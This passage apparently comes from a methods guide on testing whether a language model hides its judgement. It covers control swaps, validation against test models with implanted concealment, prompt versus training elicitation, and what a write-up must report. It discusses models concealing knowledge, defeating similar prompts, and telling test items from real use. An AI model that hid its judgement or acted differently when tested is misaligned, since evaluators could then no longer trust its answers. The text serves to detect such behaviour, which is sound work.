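The remaining alternative is a readout fault that happens to affect water plans. To test for this, the evaluator changes only the owner of the reservoir, from a public utility to a brewery. The model now condemns 168 of the 200 dangerous plans and 7 of the harmless ones. It can therefore read the appendices correctly, and the verdict is "suppressed".

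That verdict is only as strong as the validation behind it. The procedure accuses 70% of the test models that hide their judgement and 10% of the others, so an accusation multiplies the odds of concealment by seven. If the evaluator had thought concealment as likely as not, the probability rises to 88%. If they had thought it a one-in-five possibility, it rises to 64%. (This calculation uses only the verdict and ignores how clear the individual results were.)

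Slightly different results would have changed the verdict. If the model had scored 95% on the forced choice about water, the verdict would have been "reluctant". If the unrelated questions and answers had led the model to condemn 90 of the harmless water plans as well, d′ would have fallen to 0.80, and the test would have shown only that the model had become more critical. If no other method had then brought out a distinction between harmful and harmless plans, the verdict would have been "undetermined". If the model had done as badly on dairies as on water and no method had improved its answers, the successful probe would have suggested that the model has information it doesn't use.

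### Why a failed attempt proves less

If a model reliably separates new twins after elicitation, it already had the ability to tell them apart, provided that the method didn't teach it how and the twins don't give the answer away. A failed elicitation shows only that the methods tried didn't work. None of the team's prompts worked on Cedar, but a single training example did. A team without permission to train Cedar would have gone on trusting it.

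Failing to find concealment is still evidence against it, and validation measures how strong that evidence is. If the invented procedure had found no sign of concealment, the probability that the model was hiding its judgement would have fallen from 50% to 25%, since the procedure misses 30% of the models that hide their judgement and clears 90% of the others. But this assumes that the model hides its judgement in a way the test models do. If the procedure catches only 20% of models whose concealment arose naturally, the probability falls only to 47%, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing. "Probably unable" is therefore the strongest negative verdict available. Trying several methods helps less than one might expect, because a model that defeats one prompt will often defeat similar ones.

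### What the write-up must state

Someone who reads the verdict should be able to see what would overturn it. The write-up should give:

- the exact version of the model, its system prompt, its temperature, whether it reasoned before answering, and what access the evaluator had to its weights
- where the answer key came from, and why the evaluator believes that training discourages this conclusion
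- the number of independent items, with hits and false alarms for each topic and condition, and how refusals and hedges were counted
- every elicitation method the evaluator tried, including those that failed, with the results of the same methods on harmless twins and on models that lack the ability
- misses and false alarms for each kind of test model, how its makers implanted the concealment, and the evidence that it holds the knowledge it hides
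- how well the model can tell the test items from real use, and whether its answers differ between the two
- the verdict, the most plausible alternative, and the result that would have changed the evaluator's mind
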